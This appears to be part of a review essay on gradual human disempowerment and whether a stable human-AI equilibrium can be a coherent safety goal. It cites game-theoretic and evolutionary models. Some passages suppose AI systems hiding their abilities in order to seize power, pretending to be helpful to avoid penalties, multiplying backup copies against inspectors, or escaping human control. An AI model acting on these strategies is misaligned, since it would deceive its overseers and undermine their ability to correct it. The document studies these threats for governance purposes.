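Culture is harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations, which entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The pattern did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems reproduced it easily. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment would begin in culture, because culture forms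 the values people use to govern the economy and the state. As early evidence, it claims that social-media recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections. Researchers still dispute how large those effects were, so this evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

### Testing the argument

Kulveit and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism and some historical comparisons, but they don't measure how far the process has gone. Later work describes some of the steps in more detail. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests that workers will compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, the economy could drift away from what people want while people still hold the jobs, and employment figures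 would not show the change.

The change might also be less gradual than the name implies. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how companies combine human and machine workers. Improvements in AI can reduce the human share smoothly where companies employ both, but where each company is all human or all machine, a small improvement can put every human company out of business at once. For example, human companies that make a product for £10 survive while machine companies make it for £10.10, but none can compete if the machine companies' cost falls to £9.90. A sudden collapse would be harder to ignore than a slow decline, but it would leave people less time to respond.

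*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a flow chart to trace the economic route from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who can't afford basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the chain, through managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people's needs are met. The chart helps identify where governments could act, but it doesn't show that society is likely to follow this path.

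The philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), criticises Kulveit and colleagues for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He argues that in their account every feedback makes things worse and people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have organised, gone on strike, passed laws and refused to use inventions. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

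To explain why people might not notice and coordinate, Kulveit and colleagues point to the competitive pressure that Aguirre also describes, and add that AI could make it harder for people to organise. This explains why resistance might fail, but doesn't show that it must. The calls in 2026 to slow AI development are an example of the resistance Jedlička has in mind, and President Trump's rejection of them illustrates the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. Jedlička himself thinks the most serious disruption may come from social conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI, possibly before it arrives.

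Another possible defence is for people to own the AI systems, so that the profits belong to people and governments can tax and redistribute them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people prosperous, but they doubt it would keep them in charge, since owners would face the same competitive pressure to let AI make their decisions. They also don't think aligning each AI with its user is enough. A perfectly loyal adviser to a company might recommend replacing the staff, and its rivals' advisers would recommend the same. But loyal advisers could also help citizens see what was happening and draft laws to stop it, so alignment would give people better means of resisting the pressure even if it didn't remove it.

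Even a large loss of influence might not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI doesn't by itself meet either condition, just as a city that depends on its power station can still vote to replace it. The danger is greater if people can no longer run the economy without AI, because threatening to switch it off would then mean threatening to ruin themselves. Bales's disenfranchised humans, who live comfortably in a civilisation they can't steer, might keep the full legal right to take back control but be unable to bear the consequences of using it.

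## Whether a stable equilibrium is a coherent safety target

Stability means only that a state lasts or comes back after a disturbance. A society that could not switch off its AI systems without ruining itself might be very stable, so a safety goal also has to specify which states are worth keeping.

### Stable outcomes that nobody wants

Extinction is the most stable outcome, and captivity can last too. In *Architects of Our Own Demise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Roko (2023) recalls an animated film in which machines defeat humanity, breed the survivors in pods and plug them into a simulation without their consent. People could also end up as pets, comfortable but with no say in anything important.

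| Outcome | Why it could last | Do people survive? | Do they influence their future? | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody is left to change it | No | No | No |
| Captivity in pods | The machines control every way out | Yes | No | No |
| Humans as pets | The AI likes things as they are, and people are too weak to object | Yes | Only in small matters | No |
| One person rules through obedient AI | No rival can challenge the ruler | Yes | Only the ruler does | Only the ruler can |
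| People govern AI systems that they can replace | Enough people and institutions defend the arrangement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Roko wanted a "stable equilibrium where humans are still the primary beneficiaries of civilization". This is a better target than stability alone because it specifies who should benefit, which rules out a world where machines farm people. But it doesn't require humans to have any influence. A world where machines held people captive and spent most of its energy on giving them a delightful simulation would still meet it.

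Requiring that people be the "primary" beneficiaries can also be too strict. People who received only 0.1 per cent of the Sun's output would not meet that requirement, but they would have far more energy than they do now and might be rich and free. A minimum level of each thing that matters would therefore be a better test than a share of the total, although people with a tiny share would have to worry about whether the AI could take it back.

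Roko thought alignment would not be enough, because even honest and controllable AIs would fight on behalf of quarrelling humans and might displace people as an invasive species does. One commenter replied that either a complete technical solution or competent global government would mostly be enough by itself. Another objected that, without good government, everyone would have to rely on whoever controlled the AI to turn down almost unlimited power. That objection is sound, since an AI could be perfectly aligned with a dictator. Roko later added a note that he had significantly changed his mind, without explaining how.

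*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes three permanent losses that a safety goal should rule out: human extinction, the loss of the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation, and the loss of meaningful human influence. Avoiding one doesn't mean avoiding the others. The losses can also overlap, so if each had a probability of 10 per cent, the chance of avoiding all three could be between 70 and 90 per cent.

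An equilibrium can be stable even if people can reverse their decisions, provided that what has to last is their ability to change everything else. A democracy may replace its government every few years and still be stable, because the elections continue. Similarly, people might give an AI new powers and remove them many times, as long as no decision took away their ability to make the next one.

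This does conflict with Salib and Goldstein's bargain. Because of the commitment problem, an AI has little reason to trust rights that people can withdraw at will. People could make the rights slow and difficult to withdraw, as many constitutions do, but they can't make a promise fully binding and remain fully free to change their minds.

### An equilibrium that collapses, and a stable state that isn't an equilibrium

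An arrangement between humans and AI could be a Nash equilibrium without being able to recover from a small shock, and the reverse is also possible.

Suppose people employ 1,000 inspectors to watch an AI, and the AI keeps 1,000 backup copies of itself. Each side is content with 1,000 while the other stays at 1,000, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But suppose each side also wants to answer any surplus on the other side with one 1.5 times as large. If a fault creates 10 extra copies, people hire 15 more inspectors. The AI then raises its surplus to about 23 copies, people raise theirs to about 34 inspectors, and so on. After 12 responses, the latest surplus is about 1,300, although neither side wanted an arms race.

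Each exchange of responses multiplies the surplus by the product of the two sides' reaction strengths. The arrangement recovers if that product is less than 1:

| People's reaction | AI's reaction | Product | Surplus copies after five exchanges, starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 577 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 76 |

All three cases have the same Nash equilibrium, but only one is dynamically stable. If people react mildly, they can compensate for an AI that reacts too strongly, but only up to a point.

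Suppose that regulators allow an AI 100 units of computing power a day, and an automatic scheduler removes half of any excess each night. If a fault gives the AI 110 units, its use falls to 105 the next day, then to 102.5, and gradually returns to 100. The arrangement is dynamically stable, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because an AI that benefited from more computing power would gain by taking it. If it took ten extra units once, it would get 20 in total before the excess disappeared. If it took ten every day, its use would settle at 120. A penalty worth more than 20 units for each ten-unit theft would remove the incentive.

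To last, an equilibrium between humans and AI would need protection against both accidents and deliberate defection. The scheduler provides only the first, and the Nash condition, under which neither side gains by deviating alone, provides only the second.

Mathematicians have studied this mismatch beyond these simple examples. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) examines players who repeatedly adjust their behaviour in small steps, with each player moving in the direction that most improves its own payoff. Much of machine learning works this way. Some games have Nash equilibria that such players almost never reach, and some have resting points that attract the players but are not Nash equilibria.

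Changing how fast one player learns relative to the other can also make a resting point stable or unstable, as examples in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) show. An arrangement that is stable while humans and AI adapt at similar speeds might therefore become unstable if the AI began to adapt much faster. However, both works concern players that follow simple rules, and players that could foresee instability might avoid it.

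### When the resting point moves

Both definitions of stability take the situation as fixed, but every new AI model changes what each side can do and what it stands to gain. Lo and Zhao (2026) study this in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, using a model from evolutionary biology. In their model, AI systems spread when people deploy them, and the types that spread fastest become common. Each system spends its resources either partly on helping people or entirely on its own spread. Helping leaves fewer resources for spreading, so systems that don't help normally spread faster.

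But systems that share the same software can all fail together, and people can choose which ones to repair. If people favour the systems that helped them, helping works like insurance. When people offer no other reward, Lo and Zhao's results imply that selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(*a* + 1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1)

Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation, and *c* is the proportion of its resources that a system gives up by helping. The accuracy with which people direct repairs to helpful systems is *s*, with 50 per cent meaning that they don't discriminate at all. The AI's capacity to repair itself, divided by people's capacity to repair it, is *a*. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero. In one set of simulations, *p* was 10 per cent, *c* was 20 per cent, and people needed a share of at least 32 per cent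 to keep flourishing as AI became more abundant:

| Accuracy of human repairs | AI's repair capacity compared with people's | Share of helpful behaviour | Enough for people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | None | None | No |
| 80 per cent | None | 20 per cent | No |
| 90 per cent | None | 39 per cent | Yes |
| 90 per cent | One-tenth | 28 per cent | No |
| 90 per cent | Four-tenths | None | No |

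An AI population can therefore stay partly helpful but not helpful enough. A working arrangement can also fail if AI systems become slightly better at repairing themselves, even when human behaviour stays the same.

The outcome also depends on chance. Lo and Zhao ran two simulations from the same starting point with different random failures. In one, five shared failures slowed the AI population during the first human generation, and people had time to grow strong enough to keep it helpful. The other had only one early failure, and the human population declined towards zero. In 52 per cent of 1,000 runs from that starting point, people came out ahead within ten generations.

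When the AI could not repair itself at all, the simulation never settled. The AI population grew and the human population declined, which left fewer people to repair the AI after failures. The AI population then collapsed, the human population recovered, and the cycle began again. In this version, the human population can't shrink to zero, so people have some protection even without a stable equilibrium. But few people would accept repeated collapses as a safety goal.

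The model also counts any outcome in which both populations keep growing as "coexistence." By that standard, chickens, with more than 20 billion alive, would count as coexisting successfully with humans. Lo and Zhao say their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the quantities in them are hard to estimate.

### Staying within acceptable bounds

A weaker goal is to keep conditions acceptable while they change. A ship crossing an ocean never settles in one place, but it is safe as long as the crew keep it in deep enough water. For humans and AI, the process would look like this:

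> AI or society changes → people check each limit → a measure comes close to its limit → people restrict, correct or replace the AI → the measure recovers → AI or society changes again

This goal requires enough time to act, but not a fixed equilibrium. Suppose a country can now run 70 per cent of its essential services without AI and wants to keep that figure at 40 per cent or above. If growing reliance on AI reduces it by 4 percentage points a year, and the country takes six years to notice, pass a law and train people, the figure falls to 46 per cent before it starts to recover. If reliance grows twice as fast, it falls to 22 per cent. The country's margin above its minimum has to be larger than the fastest expected annual decline multiplied by the delay in years.

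A trend alone can't show whether the country is safe. If it could run only 30 per cent of its services without AI for decades, it would be stable but below its safe minimum the whole time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about the gap between what AI can do and what people can control, which may already be too wide even if it is steady, or may remain tolerable for some time even as it grows.

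People might also keep moving the limits. If they lowered a limit by a tenth each time they came close to it, seven cuts would more than halve it without anyone ever breaking the rule in force. This resembles the gradual concessions in Fearon's model of war. Changing a limit should therefore be harder than changing an ordinary policy.

### How much people would have to know

People would still need to understand the AI to know whether an equilibrium was stable. Suppose that an AI would gain 100 by seizing power and lose 50 if it tried and failed. Trying would benefit it on average if its chance of success were above one in three. People who estimated that chance at 20 per cent would think the equilibrium was stable. But if the AI had hidden some of its abilities and the true chance was 40 per cent, it would have a reason to try.

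Defenders of the goal can reply that incentives may require less knowledge than proof does. If the AI lost 900 instead of 50 when an attack failed, attacking would leave it worse off on average unless its chance of success was above 90 per cent. People would then need to know only a rough upper limit on its abilities. They would also be dealing with particular AIs, so it would not matter that the safety of programs in general is undecidable. A bus company can deter fare dodgers without knowing why they travel, because nearly everyone dislikes paying a fine.

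To deter an AI, people would still have to know something about what it wants, because they can't assume it dislikes what they threaten it with. An AI that cared only about finishing its current task might be indifferent to a punishment that came afterwards.

Lo and Zhao show both the strength and the weakness of this reply. In one version of their model, people limit the spread of AI systems that they judge to be selfish, and they misjudge 10 per cent of systems in each direction. Being helpful costs a system 10 per cent of its growth, pretending to be helpful costs 15 per cent, and escaping human control costs 20 per cent. The table shows how fast each type grows, as a percentage of the maximum:

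| Penalty for systems judged selfish | Selfish | Helpful | Pretending | Escaping | Which type spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | Selfish |
| 30 per cent | 73 | 87 | 85 | 80 | Helpful |
| 90 per cent | 19 | 82 | 85 | 80 | Pretending |

Helpful systems win when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty doesn't deter selfishness enough, while a much stronger one does so much damage to helpful systems when people misjudge them that pretending becomes the better strategy.

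Incentives can therefore work even if people make mistakes and prove nothing about any individual system. Under the same formulas, though, no penalty works if people misjudge more than about 27 per cent of systems, or if what a system loses by pretending falls from 15 to 11 per cent. People need to know roughly how often they misjudge systems and how hard they are to fool, and a more capable AI might fool them more easily.

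The incentives also have to continue. If helping reduces an AI system's fitness by 5 per cent, and AI goes through 50 generations for each human generation, then ending the targeted rewards and penalties would cut the ratio of fully helpful to selfish systems by about 92 per cent within a single human generation. Somebody has to pay for the checking that makes those rewards possible. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who check AI systems lose out to people who leave the work to others, and checking disappears if everyone shares the benefits equally. Governments can avoid this by paying for inspections from taxes, as they do for food, but the model doesn't include governments.

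Mossakowski and Grass compare a peace based only on strategic incentives to what the philosopher Immanuel Kant called an armistice. They would prefer a peace that both sides also have social and moral reasons to keep. Such a peace could survive larger changes in power than a purely strategic one, but it would be harder to recognise because an AI could pretend to value peace.

### Cooperative stability

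*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, dated October 2026, proposes "cooperative stability" as a goal for a durable arrangement between humans and AI. It makes this depend on four things:

- what people want and what motivates them
- whether AI behaviour is compatible with human interests and safety
- the institutions around both sides
- who holds resources, decision rights and authority

The arrangement is acceptable while its cooperative stability, *S*, stays above a minimum: *S*(*t*) > *S*_min at every time *t*. This is a version of staying within bounds, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that the formula doesn't describe an equilibrium in game theory. It also acknowledges that it gives no scale for *S* and no rule for combining the four parts, so for now cooperative stability is a list of things to consider, and nobody can test the inequality directly.

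A stable human-AI equilibrium may not be worth reducing to a single number. If a country's score for economic benefit rose from 60 to 100 while its score for people's power to challenge decisions fell from 60 to 20, the average would stay the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests that separate measures may be more informative, because economic benefit, oversight, people's power to challenge decisions and the ability to recover can move in different directions.

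It also distinguishes robustness, staying within acceptable conditions during a change, from resilience, which includes restoring essential functions and human influence after a disruption. A hospital whose AI never fails may be robust. To find out whether it is resilient, managers would have to switch the AI off for a day and see whether staff could still treat patients. Passing the test would be evidence of resilience only to that kind of disruption.

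Despite its name, the proposal is close to sufficient control, with more attention to institutions and the long term. It defines coexistence as an arrangement in which people can still correct, restrict and replace AI systems, and it doesn't assume that those systems have interests of their own. Salib and Goldstein's bargain is for AIs that people can no longer reliably direct, so it wouldn't meet this definition even if it produced a lasting peace.

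### What a usable goal would have to state

Chakraborty, whose ecological model counts any resting point as an equilibrium, also lists principles for a good one. They include limits on AI autonomy, benefits for both sides, reversible decisions, AI that people can understand, and governance by several authorities instead of one. These describe the right kinds of outcome, but a usable goal would also need limits, a period and a way to tell whether people had met it. For example, a country that let an AI run its electricity grid might set these conditions:

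| What the goal has to state | Example for the electricity grid |
|---|---|
| Which outcomes count, with a separate limit for each | No home loses power for more than 24 hours, elected officials decide who gets power in a shortage, and engineers can run the grid without the AI |
| Whose outcomes count | Every region meets the limits, not just the country on average |
| How long the arrangement must last | Ten years, with a review every year |
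| Which changes it must withstand | A new model that works ten times faster, the loss of two data centres or a change of government |
| How quickly it must recover | Engineers regain full control within 48 hours |
| Why each side would keep to it | The AI and its owner would lose more than they could gain by withholding power, even if the AI is twice as capable as tests suggest |
| What people must know, and how accurately | Inspectors find at least nine out of ten faults that testers have hidden in the system |
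| Who must act, and when | The regulator restricts the AI within a day if any measure comes close to its limit |
| Who may change the limits | Parliament, by two votes at least a year apart |

The numbers are only illustrations, but people could detect a failure to meet any of the conditions. The hardest condition to set is the list of changes the arrangement must withstand. If the list is short, a new model may soon make the goal obsolete, but including any AI, however capable, turns the goal into a demand for full control.
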